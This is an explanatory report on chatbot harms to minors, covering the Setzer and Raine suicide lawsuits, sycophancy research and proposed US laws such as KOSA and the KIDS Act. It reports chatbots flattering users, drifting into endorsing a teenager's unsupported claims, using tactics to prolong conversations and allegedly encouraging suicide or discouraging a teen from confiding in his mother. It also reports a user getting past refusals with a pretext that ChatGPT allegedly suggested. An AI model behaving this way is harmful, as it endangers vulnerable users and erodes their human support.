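# Chatbot harms to minors, and whether AI child-safety law should be joined to social media law such as the Kids Online Safety Act

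## Chatbots, social media and the three ways to join their rules

An AI chatbot is a program that uses an AI model to converse with people in text or speech. Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of teenagers, and researchers and state officials have linked chatbots to other harms among minors, including emotional dependence and sexual manipulation. Congress has debated a social media bill, the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), since 2022, so legislators have to decide whether to join rules for chatbots to rules for social media, and how. The House of Representatives passed a package with both kinds of rules on June 29, 2026, and sent it to the Senate. As of August 2026, Congress had enacted no law specifically on social media or chatbots, according to *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology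 and Science. On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had essentially run out of time to act on AI before the November midterm elections.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

Chatbots have existed for about sixty years. ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, picked out keywords in what the user typed and replied with scripted lines. Today's chatbots run on large language models, and nobody writes their answers in advance. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), developers first train a model on massive amounts of text until it can predict the next word in a sequence. They then adjust it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a trial-and-error process that rewards the model for producing the kind of response people prefer.

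The model replies to a message piece by piece, calculating which words are likely to come next given the conversation so far. Some chatbots also look things up; Google's Gemini, for example, uses Google Search. Because the model chooses words by probability, the same question can get different answers. JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance what a chatbot will reply. Developers can constrain replies with further training and fixed guardrails, but they often cannot work out afterwards why a particular reply appeared.

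### Companions, assistants and social networks

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built or marketed as a friend, partner or fictional character. The usual examples are Character.AI, which lets users talk to customizable characters, and Replika, which lets them choose a relationship status. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is meant for many tasks, from homework to computer code. Both kinds use the same underlying technology, and users confide in assistants too. The Congressional Research Service notes that assistants reply in a conversational tone, can recall earlier questions, and often do not steer away from emotional or intimate talk.

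Bills in Congress differ on how to separate companion chatbots from general assistants, and so on which products they would cover. The CHAT Act would cover software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, which could plausibly exclude ChatGPT. The Senate committee's version of the GUARD Act would cover a chatbot that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user," which an assistant might do with some users and not with others. JCOTS would drop the distinction from policy because it attributes the risks to technology and design features that both kinds of product share. It also accepts that products sold as companions carry heightened risks, so its argument supports covering assistants as well and gives no reason to worry less about companions.

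On a social network, a teenager mostly sees posts from friends, strangers and advertisers, which the company's software selects and ranks. With a chatbot, the company's own model writes each reply for one user, usually in private. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), or KIDS Act, reflects this difference in its definitions. A "covered platform" in its social media title must let users find and follow one another, and its primary purpose must be sharing what users make. The act defines a chatbot as an AI system that "generates or selects content in response to user inputs." A standalone chatbot with no followers and no shared posts would fall outside the platform definition.

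In practice, chatbots and social media overlap. Meta, Snapchat and TikTok all have their own chatbots, so a teenager can go from reading a friend's post to talking with a chatbot without switching to another company's product.

### Design features that may endanger minors

Researchers have linked several chatbot features to emotional harm, but the research is new. JCOTS has so far found little evidence of a causal effect across the population, and most studies can show only that a feature and a harm occur together. Some of these features also help people, for instance by giving a shy teenager somewhere to practise a difficult conversation.

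Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when that is harmful. Training on human preferences tends to produce it, since people tend to prefer agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models with human respondents and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. When given Reddit posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants who received flattering replies became surer that they were right and less willing to apologize, yet trusted those replies more. A company that follows its users' preferences therefore has little reason to fix the problem. The participants' mean age was 38, so applying these results to minors requires inference.

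Human-like personas are a second concern. Chatbots use the word "I", express simulated feelings and keep up a consistent character, which encourages users to treat them as people. Adolescents may be more susceptible because the parts of the brain that control impulses and critical thinking are still developing. A common legal remedy is a notice that the chatbot is not human, but this may not do much to counter flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that telling participants a reply came from an AI system did not reduce its influence on them, and neither did a colder, more machine-like tone.

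Memory lets a chatbot carry details from one conversation into the next, so users don't have to repeat themselves. It also lets the chatbot adapt its tone and content to one person's psychology over months, which JCOTS associates with emotional manipulation and the displacement of human relationships. One of JCOTS's policy options is to turn memory off by default for minors' accounts.

Chatbots are also available at any hour and can keep discussing a subject indefinitely. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that several companion apps responded to a user's goodbye with tactics to prolong the conversation, and that these users stayed longer than those who got a plain farewell.

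Safeguards can also weaken during long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." Its example was a chatbot that correctly points a user to a crisis line at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI has worked on this since. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports the company's claim that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced changes in May 2026 for risk that emerges gradually. Outsiders have few ways to check such safeguards, which is one of JCOTS's main complaints about the industry.

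Some analysts think legislators should leave several of these features alone. Ambrose's paper for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), advises them not to "scapegoat sycophancy" or regulate time limits. It favors parental controls and narrow safeguards against documented harms.

### How agreement builds up over a conversation

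In an invented case, a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that her best friend went to the cinema with two other girls and didn't invite her. The chatbot answers that this must have hurt, and that there may be an ordinary explanation. She writes back that there isn't one, because her friend always does this. The chatbot replies that she has noticed a real pattern and should trust her instincts. She says she might stop speaking to the friend, and the chatbot calls that a healthy boundary. When she wonders whether to hear the friend's side first, it replies that she owes nobody a conversation, offers to draft a text ending the friendship, and adds that it is always there if she wants to talk.

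Between the chatbot's first and last replies, the girl adds nothing new about her friend except the word "always". But she has grown more certain and the chatbot has agreed with her, and the model now predicts its next reply from text that includes both. The problem starts with the second reply. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy, distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing a claim the user has not supported. Saying that the evening must have hurt acknowledges the girl's concern, while confirming "a real pattern" endorses her claim after hearing only her side. The chatbot could have stayed kind and still suggested asking the friend what happened.

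Tests suggest that such drift is common. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tracked models' positions over five turns of debate. The model held the same position throughout in only 31.5% of 289 conversations. In 44% of the conversations where the user persona took a side, the model did not agree with that side at first but did by the end. The debates were about opinions and involved no teenagers, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the cinema conversation would go wrong. Recovery may also be difficult. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports that an earlier test, SycEval, found that once a model has yielded to a user's assertion, it often keeps agreeing in later turns.

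### Legal terms

Six terms recur in the bills and lawsuits.

- A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In the social media debate, as Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) explains, it would apply to harms from design features such as endless scroll and algorithmic recommendations.
- Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. A federal "floor" lets states be stricter, as the KIDS Act's title on sexual material does; a "ceiling" does not, and the SAFE BOTs Act, a House chatbot bill, would have set one by barring state laws on the same matters.
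- Section 230 is a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. It fits a social network's posts more easily than a chatbot's replies, which come from the company's own model.
- Age assurance is any method of finding out a user's age. The user may simply state a birthdate, the company may estimate age from behavior, or it may ask for an identity document.
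- A knowledge standard decides when a company counts as knowing that a user is a minor. "Actual knowledge" is hard to prove; the House version of KOSA also counts what a company "should have known."
- A private right of action lets individuals, and not only officials, sue under a law. Virginia's SB 796, a chatbot bill that legislators set aside for study, would have given one to people harmed by a chatbot and to the parents of harmed minors.

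### What the existing privacy law covers

The main federal statute on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which Congress enacted in 1998 and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. According to the Federal Register's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), it applies to online services that are directed to children under 13 or that actually know they are collecting personal information from such children. These services must notify parents and obtain verifiable consent before they collect, use or disclose the information. Parents can have it deleted, and the FTC explains that amendments made in 2025 require separate opt-in consent for targeted advertising. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with the amendments, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments*. COPPA can apply to conversational products. For example,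 *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2025) cites a case against Amazon for keeping children's voice recordings from its assistant Alexa. But COPPA protects only children under 13, and it regulates only data. A chatbot company could obtain consent, store the data properly and still offer a twelve-year-old a sycophantic companion. The KIDS Act would extend the privacy rules to teenagers but leave harms unrelated to data to other provisions.

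### Three senses of joining

People who want to join chatbot rules to social media rules can mean quite different things.

- A common standard is one legal duty that covers both products. For example, a law might require every online service that minors use to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether it shows them posts or writes them replies.
- A single package puts different rules for each product into one bill. The KIDS Act does this, with online platforms in Title II and chatbots in Title IV.
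- A trade makes one measure the price of another. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reported in June that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing KOSA and other measures.

A person can favour one way of joining the rules and reject another. Ambrose calls social media and chatbot platforms "vastly different" and objects to carrying age verification and bans over from one to the other. That objection is a reason to reject a common standard built from those tools, but it doesn't settle whether Congress should pass two separate sets of rules in one bill. A parent who wants a common duty of care might still refuse a trade that preempted a stronger chatbot law in their own state. Someone who mainly wants preemption could accept KOSA in exchange, while doubting that social media rules suit chatbots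 at all.

Opposition to a particular bill is also weak evidence about which sense of joining the rules its opponents reject. Several senators have called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, and in August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own on addictive design and chatbots. A senator could think the package's rules are too weak and still be content to see both products in one bill. A vote can also serve more than one purpose. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House negotiators expected White House support for their package, "possibly in exchange for future support of preemptive AI legislation." If so, a vote for the package was also part of a trade.

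## Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after talking for more than ten months with characters on Character.AI. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, led to an early federal ruling on whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech and whether a chatbot app is a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the app contributed to his death.

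### How Character.AI worked

Shazeer and De Freitas had built conversational models at Google. They left in November 2021 to found Character.AI and released their chatbot in September 2022. According to *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), which opened Garcia's case, users could talk to ready-made characters or make their own by filling in a name, a tagline, a short description, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually held sample dialogue. The company's model wrote everything the character said after the greeting. The app was free, with a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as faster replies, and until the summer of 2024 it was rated for ages 12 and over.

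In August 2024 Character.AI announced a $2.7 billion deal under which Google licensed its model and rehired both founders. Garcia alleged that Google had helped create the product. A Google spokesperson denied this in CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* and said Google had not yet used the licensed technology.

### What the records show and what Garcia alleged

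This account of Setzer's last year comes from chat logs, his journal, a police report and his family. He began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after turning 14. Over the following months he withdrew to his room, quit the school basketball team and was late for school six times because he could not wake up. He saw a therapist five times in November and December 2023. The therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media.

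Most of his conversations were with characters named after figures in *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys, or "Dany". He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her. His parents took away his phone on February 23, 2024, after trouble at school. He found it five days later and told the character he could "come home" to her right away. The chatbot's reply asked him to do so. Moments later he fatally injured himself, and he died about an hour after that.

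Garcia told CBS News that her son thought he would enter the character's world by dying. The character's last reply does not mention death, and a model continuing a love story could plausibly have produced it without any sign of danger in the preceding line. But Setzer had talked to the same character about suicide before. Garcia's complaint reproduces a conversation in which the character asked whether he had a plan and, when he expressed doubt, replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." In another exchange, he promised the character that he would keep living. The logs therefore support the charge that the app responded badly to warning signs, but they are weaker evidence of what he would have done without the app.

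The two sides also disagreed about who wrote the sexual messages. Character.AI lets users edit a character's replies, and its head of trust and safety, Jerry Ruoti, told CBS News that Setzer had written the most graphic ones himself. Garcia's lawyers had already written that altered messages carry the label "edited", that to their knowledge nobody had altered the messages without that label in the complaint's screenshots, and that only the company could recover the original wording of the edited ones. No court resolved the dispute.

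More broadly, Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human in order to hold users' attention and collect their data. Characters said "um", showed the three dots that signal a person typing, and often insisted that they were real people, although a disclaimer on each chat told users that everything the characters said was made up. Some characters presented themselves as therapists. The app did not check ages, although Setzer had mentioned his in conversation. The complaint lists changes that would have reduced the risk, including stopping characters from saying "I", making the disclaimers more prominent and restricting explicit material to adults. In Senate testimony in September 2025, Garcia (2025) also objected to chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

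Anyone using the app could see many of these features. The complaint's claims about what the founders and Google knew are often made "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they expect to find proof later. The central claim, that the app caused Setzer's decline, rests largely on the fact that his troubles began after he started using it. Because this is a single case and mood disorders often appear at his age, the timing cannot separate the app's effect from other causes. His attempts to get back onto the app, which included opening a new account and trying his mother's work computer, are better evidence that he had become dependent on it.

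### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Anne Conway let most of it go ahead in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025). A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim, so the ruling does not establish what the company did.

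Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because its users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. In its motion, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed claims that speech led a minor to suicide or homicide.

Conway first accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. The chatbot has no rights of its own because it is not a person. She then asked whether its output is speech. The defendants compared the chatbot to video game characters and to people on social media, but in her view they did not explain why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

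Conway looked to a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that software carries out a person's expressive choice when it removes posts because its owner rejects their message. If the owner leaves that judgment to a language model, it is less clear that any person has made such a choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second situation and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech "at this stage".

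Conway did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and the company could have raised the defense again later. Even a ruling in its favor would not have settled whether the First Amendment protects conduct such as failing to check ages. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the free-speech organization FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The critics have a point, because Conway accepted that the right in question belonged to listeners, yet her doubts were about whether a human speaker had chosen the words. The question also matters to legislators, because a law limiting what chatbots may tell minors would be much harder to defend if their replies are fully protected speech.

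Florida's strict liability rule makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but only for defective products. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and they have split over social media. A California state court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court in California compared some functions of social media platforms to physical goods. Judge Conway also relied on a Florida decision that treated the Lyft app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the information it displayed.

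Conway drew the same line here, treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concern the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, the human mannerisms or a user's inability to exclude indecent content, but not where they concern the ideas in the conversations. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That connection let the claims go forward, but a jury would have struggled with it. A missing age check is plainly separate from what a character says, but a human mannerism reaches the user as words, and a tendency to agree with a suicidal teenager comes from training and appears only in the replies.

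**Duty of care.** Under Florida law, a company usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, and Garcia conceded that Character.AI did not. Conway instead found a duty because the defendants, by releasing the app to the public, had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. This duty comes from ordinary negligence law and does not depend on a statute written for chatbots or social media.

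The remaining disputes, apart from a pleading objection that Conway rejected, went as follows.

| Claim | Defendants' objection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Garcia had not shown that she usually heeded warnings | Survived: she alleged that she would have blocked the app had she known the danger |
| Breach of a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16 | The chats did not simulate sexual activity | Survived: neither side had argued the point in detail |
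| Deceptive trade practices | No deception had harmed Setzer | Survived: characters allegedly insisted that they were real |
| Unjust enrichment | Setzer received the app's features in return | Survived: it was too early to say whether that was a fair exchange for his fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The conduct was not outrageous and was not aimed at Garcia | Dismissed, with no chance to amend |
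| Google's liability | Google neither made nor distributed the app | Survived: Google had allegedly supplied a component and knowingly assisted |

Conway also let Garcia gather evidence on whether a Florida court had authority over the two founders, who live in California. They could renew their objection after 90 days.

### Why Section 230 did not decide the case

Conway's order never mentions the Section 230 liability shield. Conway summarized the defendants' main arguments as free speech and the claim that the app is not a product. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) states that courts had "rejected Section 230 for chatbots", which may be true of other courts but is not true of Conway's order.

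Garcia's lawyers had prepared for the defense anyway. They wrote that Character.AI "is not a social media product" and that the company itself supplies the content. They also said the case involved none of the platforms in the large federal litigation over social media addiction. One of the two groups representing her was the Social Media Victims Law Center, so lawyers with a background in social media cases had a reason to insist that Character.AI was different from social media.

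User-made characters complicate the case against the company, because a stranger may have written the name, greeting and sample dialogue that shape a reply. In 2024 the BBC found characters on the platform imitating two dead British teenagers, according to Fortune (2025), and in such cases a user may have made the most offensive choice. A tester for Garcia tried to show that the company's model still controls the conversation by registering as a 13-year-old and creating a character with instructions never to kiss anyone. The character kissed the tester within a few exchanges. However, the plaintiff's side ran the tests, which lasted only about two hours. A court could still decide that Section 230 protects a company from claims about what a user wrote but leaves it liable for what its model added.

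### The settlements and the other families

AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that on January 7, 2026, the parties told the Florida court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them". The agreement covered Character.AI, both of its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The parties did not disclose the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case.

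The Colorado case concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in 2023 at age 13. In CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide*, her parents say that she became addicted to Character.AI, and that its chatbots failed to respond adequately to her pleas for help and often behaved like a "digital predator". The Texas suit, which two families filed in December 2024, did not involve a death. According to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), it alleges that one child began using the app at nine and encountered "hypersexualized" content. It also alleges that a chatbot spoke approvingly of self-harm to a 17-year-old boy and, when he complained about limits on his screen time, expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

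The cases settled before a jury could weigh the evidence on causation or an appeals court could review Conway's May 2025 reasoning on speech and products. A defendant cannot automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE points out, so an appeal would probably have had to wait for a later stage. As a trial court ruling, her order does not bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

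The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the decision would encourage more suits, but warned that early wins might give plaintiffs false hope. Plaintiffs have continued to use the product theory, including against general-purpose assistants. OpenAI faces such suits, and a North Carolina couple has sued Google for product liability over their 13-year-old daughter's use of Gemini on a school laptop. The case against Google moved to a federal court in California in November 2026, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

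### The end of open-ended chat for minors

When Garcia sued, Character.AI offered the same experience to users of every age, Ruoti told CBS News. The company said it had added a self-harm resource and would soon notify users after an hour of continuous use. In December 2024, after the Texas suit, it gave teenagers a separate model meant to avoid sensitive replies. The company still relied on users to report their own age, although a person who failed the age check could not simply try again, according to CBS News.

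On October 29, 2025, the company announced a much larger change. It would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 and would introduce age assurance. Until then, it would limit these conversations, initially to two hours a day, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). Teenagers could still create some kinds of content on the platform. Child-safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would verify ages.

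There is little evidence on how well the restriction works. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behavior that Kentucky's attorney general describes in a suit citing conversations from 2025. One reporter's test is weak evidence of how the chatbots generally reply, and weaker evidence of whether minors get past the age check. Setzer's efforts to regain access suggest that a determined teenager would look for a way around the check. Others may switch to a different app. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for a legal duty of care, warns that teenagers may prefer chatbots with fewer safeguards and that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments.

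Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) quotes a company statement citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", while Law360 reports that the company blamed high development costs, so it is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the technology to survive under license. Unless the terms of sale or a law require otherwise, a new operator could decide whether to keep the restriction on minors.

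## Adam Raine and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose assistant, since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* called it the first suit of its kind against the company. By December 1, 2026, it was one of 33 suits before the same judge, and there were no reports of a trial date or a ruling on OpenAI's liability.

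### What the Raines allege

Adam's parents found the conversations when they searched his devices after his death. The account that follows is their version, from *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025).

In September 2024 Adam asked ChatGPT about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs. In October he used it to study California's rules for new drivers and asked which degrees could lead to a career in medicine. Late that autumn he began to write about himself. He said that he was lonely and had no happiness, and that his dog and his grandmother had died and he felt nothing. ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more. A sympathetic friend could have written much the same, but might also have suggested that he see a professional.

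In December he told ChatGPT that the thought of suicide calmed him when his anxiety was bad. ChatGPT acknowledged his distress by telling him he was not alone, but it came close to endorsing the idea when it added that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts.

The Raines allege that from January 2025, ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources. Between March 22 and April 4, he told it about four suicide attempts and said nobody else knew of them. After one attempt, he tried to get his mother to notice an injury, but she said nothing. ChatGPT's reply treated her silence as proof that she could not see his pain and assured him that ChatGPT could. When he considered leaving a sign in his room so someone would stop him, the chatbot asked him not to and offered itself as the place where someone would "actually" see him. Shortly before he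 died, it offered to help him write a letter to his parents.

The Raines blame features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used: its memory, human-like manner, sycophancy, constant availability and tendency to invite another message. They also allege that Altman moved up the model's 2024 release to compete with Google, which according to the complaint "made proper safety testing impossible". They want changes including mandatory age verification, parental consent and controls for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

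In October 2025 Adam's family amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct instead of recklessness, a more serious charge that they will find harder to prove. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, states that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death to keep users engaged.

### The flagged messages

OpenAI's moderation software gives messages and images a score for how likely they are to involve self-harm, violence or sexual content. The Raines cite these figures for Adam's conversations:

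| Measure | Alleged figure |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | over 20 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

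The comparison between the first two rows is weak evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him. A reply that refers someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so appropriate replies could produce a high count. The weekly rise is more informative, because it suggests that the danger was visible in the pattern of messages well before April, even though about half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less on their own.

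According to the complaint, OpenAI's software gave the last image Adam sent a self-harm score of 0%, although anyone who had read the preceding months of conversation would have recognized the danger immediately. The Raines argue that OpenAI could have analyzed whole conversations but did not act on what they showed.

They also claim that the company's systems tracked all this "in real time", which may be harder to establish than the scores. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the family's lawyers could have calculated the scores themselves from the chat logs. If they did, the family would still need internal records to show that OpenAI detected what its tool was able to detect while Adam was alive.

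### OpenAI's answer

In a court filing on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called Adam Raine's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of the chats shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. The Raines' account partly supports this, since they describe ChatGPT repeatedly suggesting that he seek help and then continuing the conversation. Both sides' counts could be accurate. A jury would have to decide whether a referral is enough when the same chatbot goes on to discuss suicide, or discourages the user from telling his mother.

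OpenAI also said that Adam had significant risk factors for several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. The complaint partly supports this, because it reports that he told the chatbot he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it much harder to argue that his suicidal thoughts began with ChatGPT, but the family does not have to prove that. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which need not be the only factor. Safeguards may also matter most for vulnerable teenagers.

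MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that in his last weeks Adam told ChatGPT he had "repeatedly reached out to people". If he had, the chatbot was not his only confidant, but that does not rebut the allegation that it advised him against confiding in his mother.

The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI pointed to terms of use that require parental consent for minors and forbid users to bypass its protections. Adam did get past some refusals by giving a different reason for his questions, but the Raines reply that ChatGPT had suggested that reason to him. The argument about terms also seems weaker for a product that millions of teenagers use for homework, since a company can foresee that many will never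 ask a parent.

Finally, OpenAI argued that Section 230 bars the claims. Judge Conway's order in the Garcia case did not address Section 230, so the California courts could address it more directly. Matthew Bergman, whose Social Media Victims Law Center represents many of the plaintiffs, rejects the defense in Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, which covers a later suit over a user's death from mixing alcohol and drugs. If the courts accept the defense, Congress would probably need to create any duty of care for chatbots.

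OpenAI filed the full conversations under seal and said the excerpts in the complaint "require more context". Outsiders cannot judge how representative the excerpts are until the court releases the full conversations or they come up at trial.

### When an assistant becomes a confidant

*Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (Duffy, 2025) quotes the family's claim that within little more than six months ChatGPT had become "the only confidant who understood Adam", though OpenAI had not sold it to him as a friend. The product did not need to change for this to happen, because Adam kept the same account and started asking about different things.

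This is a problem for any law limited to companion chatbots. The CHAT Act's "primary purpose" test might not cover Adam's case. The GUARD Act's test, which is based on how a chatbot behaves with a user, fits it better, but it is unclear when that test would have begun to apply. It probably would not have covered his questions about driving rules in October 2024 but probably would have covered his conversations in March 2025, so the company would have needed a way to notice the change.

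Covering every assistant avoids that problem but gives strict remedies greater drawbacks. Character.AI could end open-ended chat for minors and keep its other features. If OpenAI did the same, minors would also lose the help with chemistry and Spanish. Rules for particular conduct, such as how a chatbot must respond to a minor who mentions suicide, could cover assistants without banning teenagers from using them.

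### The coordinated cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. In California, coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, who can organize the evidence and decide shared legal questions once. The plaintiffs can still have separate trials. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported the request for coordination. The Raines, who had sued first, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over.

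Bergman's firm and its partner, the Tech Justice Law Project, had asked for the cases to be coordinated because they concern the same version of the same product and largely the same alleged defects. In Garcia, the two firms had stressed that Character.AI was not a social media product. In the OpenAI cases, they compared ChatGPT's rapid spread among children to that of social media, and described their general strategy as applying product liability to both chatbot and social media companies. If the courts accept that approach, ordinary injury law would already provide a common standard for both.

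The lawyers' request gives ages for the users in the first eight suits. The table adds Mathias Habib, whose family sued in October 2026.

| User | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathias Habib | 15 | Death by suicide |
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death by suicide |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death by suicide |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death by suicide |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the request gives both) | Death by suicide |
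| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |
| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Death by suicide |

Six of these nine users were adults. A child-safety statute would not have covered them, but product liability law has no age limit. Four of the original eight suits, including Lacey's but not the Raines', rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The requirement that the act be deliberate could be a serious obstacle when the encouragement came from software.

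The proceeding had quickly grown to about two dozen suits by a hearing in July 2026, and lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift thought the litigation could last for years. By then Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and Microsoft was also a defendant. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs. These steps organize the cases and do not indicate how he views the claims.

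The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide. On April 13, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause that case while the state court dealt with Adams's death. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) explains that he doubted the state case would settle every issue in the federal one.

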